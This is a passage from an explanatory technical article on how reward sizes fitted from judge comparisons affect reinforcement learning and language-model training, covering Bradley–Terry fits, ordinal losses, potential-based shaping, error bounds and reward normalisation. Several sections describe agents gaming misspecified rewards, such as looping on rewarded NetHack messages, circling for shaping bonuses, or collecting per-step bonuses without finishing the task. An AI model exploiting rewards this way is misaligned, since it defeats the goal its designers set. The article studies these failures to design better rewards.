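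The size of the errors also sets the unit of reward. If a more careful judge preferred the open door to the key 94% of the time, the gap would double from 1.39 to 2.77, although the door would be worth no more than before. Rewards fitted to different judges are therefore not on the same scale.

Even if all this holds, the fitted gaps measure differences in worth only if the hidden value rises in proportion to worth. Suppose a judge perceives sums of money by their ratio, and so confuses $1 with $2 as often as $100 with $200. The two fitted gaps will be equal, although the real differences are $1 and $100. The first assumption is also doubtful, since Chawla and colleagues found that one fixed set of values often failed to explain a language model's comparisons.

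Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure the size of preferences directly by asking people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and the researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put them on a common scale. Replacing an error message with a proper answer about data structures was worth 6.34 on this scale, while switching to a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13.

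They then trained one model on these amounts and another on the winners alone. On new pairs, the first model's mean squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower than the second's. The second model had no data on the payment scale, so some of its error may come from using a different unit rather than from misjudging relative sizes. The payments were also hypothetical, so they may not match what people would really have given up.

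The researchers' second argument against the Bradley–Terry model is that the amounts across all pairs don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors in judging a pair. It doesn't specify how widely the true differences should vary from one pair to another.

### Asking how much better

Annotators can instead grade their preference in words, which is less demanding. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' dataset, people said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They often disagreed, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49. The kappa rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying labels and pairs without a clear winner, but this also removed many of the hardest cases.

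Researchers have changed the Bradley–Terry loss in several ways to use such grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three. If *g* is the winner's lead over the loser and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), the losses are

margin: −ln σ(*g* − *m*)

scaled: −*m* ln σ(*g*)

soft label: −*p* ln σ(*g*) − (1 − *p*) ln σ(−*g*)

The researcher chooses a larger *m* or *p* for a stronger preference. A larger *m* in the margin version requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. Setting *m* = 3 in the scaled version has the same effect as including the pair three times, so strong preferences get more influence, but the size of their gaps isn't specified. If the verdicts always agree, the best gap is unlimited in both versions. The soft label produces a finite gap, but its size comes from the researcher's choice of *p*. Setting *p* to 0.95 for "significantly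 better" gives a best gap of 2.94, and setting it to 0.65 for "negligibly better" gives 0.62.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the training data determine where one grade ends and the next begins. Their method, a form of ordinal regression, divides the possible reward gaps into intervals with thresholds ζ (zeta). The probability of a grade is

σ(ζ<sub>upper</sub> − *g*) − σ(ζ<sub>lower</sub> − *g*),

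where *g* is now the first item's lead, which may be negative, and the two thresholds are the ends of that grade's interval. For example, let "equal" run from −0.5 to 0.5, "slightly better" from 0.5 to 2, and "much better" from 2 upwards. At a gap of 1, the model gives these grades probabilities of 20%, 35% and 27%. The remaining 18% goes to grades that favour the other item. "Equal" thus has an interval of its own and no longer counts as half a win for each side.

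Learning the thresholds doesn't set the overall scale. The researchers prove that if every training pair already falls in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. In one of their experiments without a limit, both grew throughout training. The researchers therefore penalise large thresholds, and the strength of this penalty helps determine how large the rewards become.

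Afsharrad and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on graded comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The plain Bradley–Terry version made 433 errors and the ordinal version made 282. When the plain version was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal version. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal version's mistakes are much less severe, but these margins are raw differences in reward, and the penalty on thresholds makes all differences smaller. Dividing every reward from the plain version by eight would reduce its mean error margin to 0.48 without correcting any errors.

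The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does how accurately the model predicts the grade itself. On 448 new pairs, the ordinal version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the three older losses, and the best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the ordinal version recovered some information about size, though far from all of it.

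The benefit to ranking was less clear. The researchers trained three base models on two datasets, and their preferred ordinal method had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six cases. In another test, they randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade, and the average hardly changed, from 0.843 to 0.846. RewardBench only measures which answer gets the higher reward, so a model can do well on it even with very imprecise information about size.

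*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose A has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then A rates higher with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the distribution of ratings has the same fixed shape for every answer and only its centre differs. The newer model can also represent disagreement, for instance by splitting an answer's probability between a low and a high rating.

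A fixed scale alone doesn't give the ratings a meaning. Training only on comparisons pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom, so the better of two terrible answers may get a high rating. The method therefore labels some of the training answers good, normal or bad, and trains the model to move its probability for each labelled answer into the matching part of the scale. With four versions of Qwen2.5, these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Those benchmarks largely test whether a model picks the better answer, so they can't show how much the labels improved the absolute ratings.

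### Ratings as training data

If training needs numbers, researchers could fit the reward function to ratings instead of comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested both approaches on the same prompts and answers. Their annotators had rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, then compared the two answers to each prompt. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label. The scores are averages of RewardBench's four categories.

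| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, reading both answers together and naming the winner | 90.0 |

Ratings did slightly better than plain comparisons, but the difference nearly disappeared once the loss accounted for preference strength. The best result in the table came from using both kinds of label. They contain different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

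The last row is surprising, because reading two answers together should make it easier to tell them apart. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect the task is harder to learn, since the model has to assess both answers and then compare them. All the labels came from trained people, so the table doesn't show whether a language model's ratings would substitute equally well for its comparisons.

The ratings gave the reward model's scores a fixed zero point. The scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Scores fitted to comparisons can only be used to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. But the steps on a rating scale aren't necessarily equal. Whitfill and Slocum note that an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't literally five times as good as one rated 1.

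### When only the order has to be right

Best-of-n selection only requires the numbers to be in the right order, because any set of numbers in that order leads to the same choice. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency and argue that it is also sufficient for contextual bandits, problems in which a program makes a single choice in each situation and receives its reward at once. It isn't sufficient for every use, as the slippery path in the key-and-door game showed.

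The Bradley–Terry model is optional if only the order has to be right. Sun and colleagues propose labelling the preferred answer in each comparison a win and the other a loss, then training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single answer. The reward is the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. In the earlier example, if each of the three moments is compared with the other two equally often, the open door wins 87% of its comparisons, the key 50% and the start 13%. This gives rewards of 1.91, 0 and −1.91. The order is the same as before, but the gap between the door and the key is 1.91 instead of 1.39, and it would change again if they were compared with better or worse moments.

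The researchers compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six small language models. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, and the researchers added errors to between 5% and 38% of their verdicts. For each prompt, the fitted reward function had to choose the best of 500 answers. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong, and the classifier did better at higher error rates. The simulated annotators made errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so modeling the errors correctly did not always lead to the best choice of answers.

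## When is the order of rewards enough, and when does their size matter?

The order of rewards is enough for software that only picks the option with the highest reward. Their size also matters when training adds rewards over many steps, averages them over random outcomes, or combines them with another reward. The mathematics is the same whichever judge assigns the rewards, but each result holds only under certain conditions.

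### Choosing among finished answers

The order of rewards is enough for best-of-n selection, because changing the gaps between rewards without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. Order is also enough for an agent if it receives a single reward at the end of the episode, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and chance plays no part. Each course of action then leads to one known outcome, so the agent only has to pick the best. Most reinforcement learning tasks don't meet all three conditions.

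The order of rewards can also be insufficient when training has to produce one model for many prompts, as in the example of the chatbot that corrected dangerous medical advice. The proof by Whitfill and Slocum uses two models, each of which gives the better answer to a different one of two prompts. Two people agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so a training method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both people, and one of them gets the model that is worse by their own priorities.

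The same problem arises when one answer has to serve many people, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. If getting their preferred answer is worth 0.1 to each of the 60 and 1 to each of the 40, B brings a total benefit of 40 and A only 6. If it is worth the same to everyone, A is better, even though each person ranks the two answers the same way in both cases.

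### Multiplying and adding

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number *c* multiplies every discounted sum by *c*:

*cr*<sub>0</sub> + γ*cr*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*cr*<sub>2</sub> + … = *c*(*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The policy with the highest average total stays the same when the unit of reward changes. This removes one worry about rewards fitted to comparisons, because their unit depends on how consistent the judge was.

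An exception is training that keeps the policy partly random so that the agent continues to explore. In one version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e*<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If the agent is choosing between two actions whose *Q* differs by 1, and β is 1, it takes the better one 73% of the time. If all rewards are multiplied by five, it takes the better one 99.3% of the time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that policies of this kind stay the same under far fewer changes to the reward than the best policy does.

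Adding a constant *k* to every reward is safe only if the agent can't change the length of the episode. Over *T* steps, the constant adds

*k*(1 + γ + … + γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>) = *k*(1 − γ<sup>*T*</sup>) / (1 − γ)

to the total. If *T* is the same for every policy, each total rises by the same amount. If the agent can end the episode early or put off the end, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

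Changing the size of rewards can change an agent's best behaviour even when their order stays the same. Suppose an agent can either step into a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait and receive a small reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no step limit, a reward of 0.05 per step totals 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, so the agent should keep waiting. A reward of 0.005 per step totals only 0.5, so the agent should step into the goal. In both cases the goal's reward is larger than the reward for one step of waiting, but the best behaviour changes at 0.01 per step.

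Rewards fitted to comparisons are prone to this problem because the fit doesn't determine where zero lies. In the key-and-door example, the fitted rewards were 0 at the start, 1.39 with the key in hand and 2.77 with the door open. Suppose the reward at the goal is 4.16. If the agent receives the fitted reward at every step, it collects a total of 277 by standing in the doorway forever, so it should never go to the goal. Subtracting 5 from every reward fits the comparisons equally well, but waiting in the doorway then gives a reward of -2.23 per step, so the agent should go to the goal as soon as it can.

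A negative constant can make an agent better off ending the episode early. Suppose a pool of lava beside the agent ends the episode with a reward of −10. After the subtraction, an agent that already has the key loses 3.61 at every step. If it needs 20 more steps to open the door, it loses about 66 in total, so it does better by walking into the lava.

### Stretching the gaps

Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can change the best policy even when the order stays the same. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and an agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take B. If B were worth 0.4 instead, the agent should gamble. A judge that ranks the outcomes correctly gives the order A, B, C in both cases.

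The only changes that preserve every choice between gambles are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Skalse and colleagues take this result from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the main step is short. Let *u* be the value of an outcome. For any A, B and C in descending order, some probability *p* of winning A rather than C makes the gamble exactly as good as B:

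*u*(B) = *p* *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) *u*(C)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*u*(B) − *u*(C)) / (*u*(A) − *u*(C)).

A new set of values that leads to the same choices must give the same *p*, so B must lie at the same fraction of the distance from C to A. The new values of A and C therefore determine every value between them.

Comparisons can show how much better one outcome is than another if the judge compares gambles instead of outcomes. If B ranks between A and C, preferring B to an even chance of A or C shows that B's value lies in the upper half of the range between them. Ten such questions, with the odds adjusted each time to halve the remaining interval, would place B within a thousandth of the range. This only works if the judge evaluates gambles consistently. That is doubtful for language models, since four recent ones ranked gambles one way when choosing between them and another way when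 setting prices for them.

Even without chance, the size of rewards matters when they are added over several steps. Suppose one route gives a reward of 0.6 twice and another gives 1 and then 0. The first route is better, with a total of 1.2 compared with 1. If each 0.6 becomes 0.4, the first route totals 0.8 and the second is better, although the order of the individual rewards hasn't changed. A judge that compared whole routes instead of single steps could choose correctly in both cases without estimating the size of any reward.

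In an ideal case, we could work out the exact sizes of rewards from a judge's occasional errors. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge that compares every possible stretch of play, including single steps and a stretch with no steps, which sets the zero point for reward. If the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a known error rate, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and no one has shown that language models make errors of this form.

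Some changes in the size of rewards don't affect the best policy, because it depends only on average reward. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward of 0.7 for either outcome has the same average, so the best policy is the same. But if a change in the environment raises the success rate to 95%, the first reward averages 0.95 and the second still averages 0.7. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that leads to the right policy in one environment can give almost arbitrary guidance in another where the same actions have different chances of success.

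### Adding a judge's reward to a task reward

Researchers often add a judge's reward to one that the task already provides, as in some of the NetHack experiments. The agent then receives

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> + λ*r*<sub>judge</sub>,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the judge's reward counts. Multiplying only the judge's part by a constant can change the best policy, because it changes the exchange rate between the two rewards.

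For example, suppose a direct route earns 0.9 from the task and 2 from the judge, while a detour earns 0.7 and 6. At λ = 0.01, the direct route wins by 0.92 to 0.76. At λ = 0.1, the detour wins by 1.3 to 1.1. The two are equal at λ = 0.05. If λ is 0.03 and a more consistent judge doubles all the fitted rewards, the effect is the same as raising λ to 0.06, so the agent should switch to the detour even though the judge's ranking hasn't changed.

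If the judge's total reward differs by at most *B* between any two policies, the best policy under the mixed reward earns at most λ*B* less from the task than the best policy for the task alone. The judge's reward can't make up for a larger loss, because it adds at most λ*B*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and judge's rewards between 0 and 1, *B* is 100. Setting λ to 0.005 then limits the loss to 0.5, which is half the value of a goal worth 1.

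### Potential-based shaping

A 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add extra rewards of any size to guide learning without changing the best policy. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show how added rewards can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle on a short path. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To help the rider learn, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so a rider who keeps going forward and back gains 1 per round trip without limit. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point because it received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away.

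The remedy is to give each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and to reward only changes in potential. A step from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

On the bicycle path, where there is no discount, a step back now loses the 3 that the step forward gained. Going forward and back lowers the total reward by 2, just as it did without the extra reward.

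Over an episode that visits states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*T*</sub>, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)] + … + γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>[γΦ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*T*−1</sub>)] = γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. In an episode that never ends, the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

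The table applies this to the key-and-door game with γ = 0.9, treating each stage as one step. The potentials are 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key and 0.6 with the door open. The goal ends the episode, so its potential is also 0.

| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Start to key | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 | 0.270 |
| Key to open door | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Open door to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.6 = −0.60 | −0.486 |
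| Total | | 0 |

The agent gets an early bonus for picking up the key and loses it at the end. Waiting in the doorway doesn't help, because the agent loses 0.06 per step. Over time this adds up to 0.6, the same amount it loses on reaching the goal.

Shaping lowers *Q* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), for every action in state *s*, so the ranking of actions and the gaps between their values stay the same. Shaping therefore also preserves the partly random policies that multiplying the rewards would change. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as initial estimates of *Q*. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential just as it can correct a bad initial estimate.

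Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply this to a judge. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward function to a vision-language model's comparisons of images, much as in *RL-VLM-F*, but use it as the potential:

Φ(*s*) = 0.9 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*r*(*s*)</sup>),

with Φ = 0 in states that end the episode. Here *r*(*s*) is the fitted number, and the formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 0.9. The task pays 1 for reaching the goal, so a final step there still earns at least 0.1 after the agent gives up its potential. A much larger potential would leave the best policy unchanged but turn the final step into a penalty, which could discourage an agent that had only just found the goal.

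With this method, incorrect comparisons can slow learning but can't make a worse policy optimal, even if the potential changes during training. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the fitted reward directly to the task reward, agents sometimes learned worse policies. But the method only preserves the policy that is best under the task reward. If the potential were the only source of reward, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), and the agent would have nothing to learn.

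Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, use a similar reward without this guarantee. A language model compares consecutive states, and the agent's reward is the change in the fitted score:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The aim is to limit the damage from unreliable comparisons. If the judge prefers each of two states half the time, their fitted scores are equal and moving between them earns no reward. The reward is then uninformative rather than misleading.

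The formula has no γ in front of the new score, so the discounted sum doesn't cancel completely, and the agent earns more by reaching high scores early. It no longer gains by dawdling, since standing still earns 0 and going from an open door at 0.6 to the goal at 1 earns 0.4. But the size of the scores still matters when the result of an action depends on chance. On the slippery path, which reaches the goal seven times in ten, Judge A's scores give an average change of 0.78 − 0.8 = −0.02, so the agent would stay at the door even though taking the path is better.

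### How much error is safe?

A judge's estimates can lead to a good choice even when they are inexact or in the wrong order. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the loss from a single choice. If every estimated value is within ε (epsilon) of the true one, choosing the highest estimate loses at most 2ε compared with the best choice.

Let *Q* be the true values and *q* the estimates, and suppose the best option is *a* but the judge's highest estimate is for *b*. Then

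*Q*<sub>*a*</sub> − *Q*<sub>*b*</sub> = (*Q*<sub>*a*</sub> − *q*<sub>*a*</sub>) + (*q*<sub>*a*</sub> − *q*<sub>*b*</sub>) + (*q*<sub>*b*</sub> − *Q*<sub>*b*</sub>) ≤ ε + 0 + ε.

The first and last brackets are at most ε by assumption, and the middle one can't be positive because *b* has the highest estimate. If the best option leads the second best by more than 2ε, the choice must be right.

Judge A's mistake on the slippery path fits this bound. It valued the path at 0.78 instead of 0.7 and stopping at 0.8 instead of 0.6. The larger error is 0.2, so the loss can't exceed twice that, or 0.4. The actual loss was 0.1. Subtracting the same number from both estimates doesn't change the choice, and subtracting 0.14 reduces both errors to 0.06 and the bound to 0.12.

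Small errors in rewards can still do a lot of harm when the agent adds rewards over a long episode. If every reward is within ε of its true value, the total for any policy can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The agent may therefore choose a policy whose true total is up to 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. At a discount factor of 0.99 this is 200ε, so an error of 0.01 per step could lose the agent 2 units of reward, twice the value of a goal worth 1.

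### Predicting results before running a program

Lee, Yang and colleagues developed their theory for agents that write machine-learning programs. Such an agent proposes many programs, runs them and keeps the best, but a single run can take hours. A language model can instead act as a world model, predicting the result of a run. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trains agents this way. The software reads a score from each predicted result, subtracts the group's average score, and uses the difference as the training signal. If every score is 0.2 too high, the subtraction removes the error, but it doesn't correct errors in the gaps between scores.

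Lee, Yang and colleagues propose a world reward model, which predicts which program will do better without predicting the run itself. They prove that a method that predicts the run first, however long it reasons, can't choose better than the best possible direct method with the same information. This holds as long as neither method gathers new evidence, for instance by running a program on part of the data. The proof concerns ideal methods, so it doesn't show which of two actual models will choose better.

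Predicting a run in stages can also let errors accumulate. If a run has ten stages and each stage's prediction is off by at most 0.02, the error in the final value can reach 0.2. The bound then allows a loss of 0.4 from one choice.

In another example, the world model learns mostly irrelevant information. Two programs succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and the record of each run contains one entry for success and ten unrelated entries. The unrelated entries are positive 10% of the time for the better program and 90% of the time for the worse one. A model that fits a single rate to all 11 entries estimates 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so it always picks the worse one. World models used in practice aren't limited to a single rate, but they also train on long logs in which only a few tokens concern the result.

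To test the idea, the researchers trained ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 pairs of programs, each labelled with the actual winner. The table shows how often different methods picked the program with the better final test score.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ForeCritic | 79.4% |
| The same model before this training | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 53.1% |
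| Running both and comparing their validation scores | 72.2% |

The comparison isn't exact. The figures for DeepSeek, GPT-5.1 and the validation scores come from an earlier study of the full collection, and Qwen was tested on only about four-fifths of the 12,438 pairs used for ForeCritic. ForeCritic was also trained on other programs for the same 26 tasks. Its accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it. On 91 pairs from another source, its accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 63.7% for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the difference could be due to chance.

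ForeCritic also made three programming agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. No agent's average score fell by more than 0.01, but the researchers ran each agent only once per task. When they used a selector that was right on 56% of pairs, all three agents scored lower than before.

Despite the paper's title, ForeCritic predicts a winner, not the size of a reward. Lee, Yang and colleagues explain why this can matter. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. A perfect predictor of winners would choose the second because it wins slightly more often. But the second program's average score is only 0.31, so the first is the better choice unless only winning counts.

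One of the agents searches using ForeCritic's estimate of the probability that a new program beats the best one so far, instead of the program's measured score, so a tiny but certain improvement gets a higher number than a large but doubtful one. The researchers leave predicting a program's score to future work. Their results therefore support learning comparisons from real outcomes but don't show whether a model could learn the size of the differences as well.

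## How much does reward size change training in practice?

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect whether an agent ever finds that policy. Most training methods use the size of the reward to set how much they change the policy after each batch of experience. Developers therefore rescale, clip or group rewards before training on them, and in some experiments these steps determined whether the agent learned anything. One common method for training language models discards the overall size of the rewards, so a judge's smallest errors can affect training as much as real differences in quality.

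### Why size affects learning

Suppose a chatbot gives answer A with probability *p* and answer B otherwise, where *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) and training can change *z*. The average reward is *p r*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*) *r*<sub>B</sub>, and the usual methods move *z* in proportion to the slope of this average:

slope = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

At *p* = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, and a gap of 0.001 gives a slope of 0.00025. The best policy is to choose A in both cases, but the smaller gap makes each update a thousand times smaller. Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each update by the typical size of recent ones. This removes most of the effect of multiplying every reward by the same constant, but not the effect of reward sizes that vary from one prompt to the next.

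Many agents also learn to predict their future reward, and training uses the prediction as a baseline for judging outcomes. The predictions start near zero, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the early errors ten times as large and the squared errors a hundred times as large. In ONI, the NetHack system with three kinds of judgement, the predictions and the policy share an underlying network, so large prediction errors also disturb the layers the policy uses.

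Reward size also sets the balance between reward and exploration. Soft actor-critic, a method from 2018, adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In the original experiments, small rewards left the policy almost uniformly random, while large ones soon made it almost fixed, often before the agent had found the best behaviour. A later version adjusts the bonus's weight automatically.

DeepMind trained its 2013 Atari agents with every positive reward set to 1 and every negative reward set to −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent gets 1 for either. In 2016, DeepMind researchers proposed adaptive normalisation as an alternative to this clipping. It rescales the quantities the network has to predict, using a running record of their average and spread, which preserves the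 difference between a pellet and a ghost.

### From a fitted number to a usable reward

In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues processed the numbers fitted to their judge's comparisons in three steps. They first subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. They then set every reward below the median to zero. Finally, they divided each reward by *N*³, where *N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The table applies these steps to three NetHack messages, using invented fitted numbers with an average and median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

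| Message | Fitted number | Normalised | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden door | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Picking up gold | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Kicking the pet kitten | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step removes the arbitrary zero and unit, which comparisons don't determine. If fitting had produced numbers 10 higher, the average would also be 10 higher and the normalised values would be the same. The median shifts with the numbers too, so the cut-off always falls in the same place in the ranking.

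The cut-off is meant to reduce noise from an imperfect judge, but it also discards information. In *Motif*, the message for kicking the kitten has one of the lowest fitted rewards, but after the cut-off it gets the same reward as a blank message. The agent's only incentive to avoid kicking the kitten is then the time it wastes.

The division by *N*³ changes the reward most. Repeating a message forever earns at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2 times its first reward. In the key-and-door game, an agent could collect 277 without the division by standing in the doorway and receiving 2.77 at every step. It could collect no more than about 3.3 with the division and one message for the open door. The division also changes the order of rewards. In the table, gold found for the first time earns more than a second hidden door. This departure from the judge's ranking is deliberate, because the judge had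 no information about how often each message had already appeared.

Zheng and colleagues used the same division in all three versions of ONI. In the version based on comparisons, new messages kept arriving during training, so they replaced the fixed average and standard deviation with running ones and gave no reward to messages below the running average.

The last choice is the coefficient λ that multiplies the judge's reward before the software adds it to the game's.

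| Source of the judge's reward | λ when the game rewards its score | λ when the game rewards one distant goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Motif*, comparisons | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ONI, comparisons | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ONI, predicted labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ONI, table of labels | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both teams also multiplied the game's own reward, by 0.1 when the task was to raise the score and by 10 when it was to reach a distant goal. Finding the Oracle earns 50 points, so it counts as 500, while a message one standard deviation above average in *Motif* counts as 0.1 the first time it appears. The judge's reward can guide the agent towards the Oracle, but it is very unlikely to outweigh the reward for finding it.

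### Which of these steps matter?

Both teams varied their settings and found that the visit count mattered by far the most. On the game-score task, *Motif* worked about equally well with a wide range of cut-offs and exponents, but failed when Klissarov and colleagues removed the count. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, which a human player would pick up and use. The agent has no action for using these items in this version of the task, so it kept returning to them in an endless loop.

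The visit count was just as important for Zheng and colleagues' simpler method, which uses word similarity instead of a judge. Without the count, its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tried.

A visit count isn't enough by itself, though. Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of 1 for every message instead of the fitted number. These agents made no meaningful progress towards the Oracle, so the judge's preferences must have contributed something.

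The balance between the two rewards had a smaller but visible effect. In *Motif*, agents reached the highest game scores when the coefficients of the judge's reward and the game's reward were both around 0.1. As the game's coefficient rose, results declined until they matched those of agents trained on the game's reward alone. In ONI, the label-based versions needed a larger λ for distant goals and a smaller one for the game score, while the comparison-based version was less sensitive to λ.

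The exact size of the label-based reward hardly mattered in ONI. The network that predicts labels gives each message a probability of being helpful, and ONI normally turns this into a reward of 1 or 0. Using the probability itself as the reward gave similar results, but this was a weak test of fine-grained rewards. Each message had only one label, so nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by the end of training.

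### When reward code pays too often

Reward code can set rewards at the wrong size, with no later step to correct them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for MiniGrid tasks, including the key-and-door game on an 8×8 grid. The two most common faults were misreading the information that the game supplies and what they call reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing.

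They had already asked Claude in the prompt for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, each given once. They also trained an agent briefly on each new reward function. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the software warned Claude that the agent was collecting bonuses without solving the task. If the success rate and average reward were both below 0.1, it warned that the bonuses were too small. Claude could then revise its code up to three times.

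In the key-and-door game, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and 97.6% of the time with the revised ones. On a harder task with a corridor, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers gave Claude the training results without describing possible faults, success fell to 68.6% in the key-and-door game and 11.5% on the corridor task. When they gave it a fixed list of typical faults, but no diagnosis of the particular agent, success was 87.6% and 70.7%, so most of the benefit came from telling Claude what to look for.

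These gains don't measure the effect of size alone, because revision also fixed the misread information. They do show how much the reward function can affect training. In the key-and-door game, agents trained with different reward functions from Claude had success rates with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when agents were retrained with the same function from a different random start.

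### Rewarding only the change

Rewarding the change in a fitted score makes some of this tuning unnecessary. Lin and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a locked door, using a score fitted to error-free rankings. To keep the agent from taking longer than necessary, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at every step, and they tried penalties of several sizes. Many of these penalties kept the agent from learning the task when the reward was the score itself, but the size of the penalty mattered much less when the reward was the change in score.

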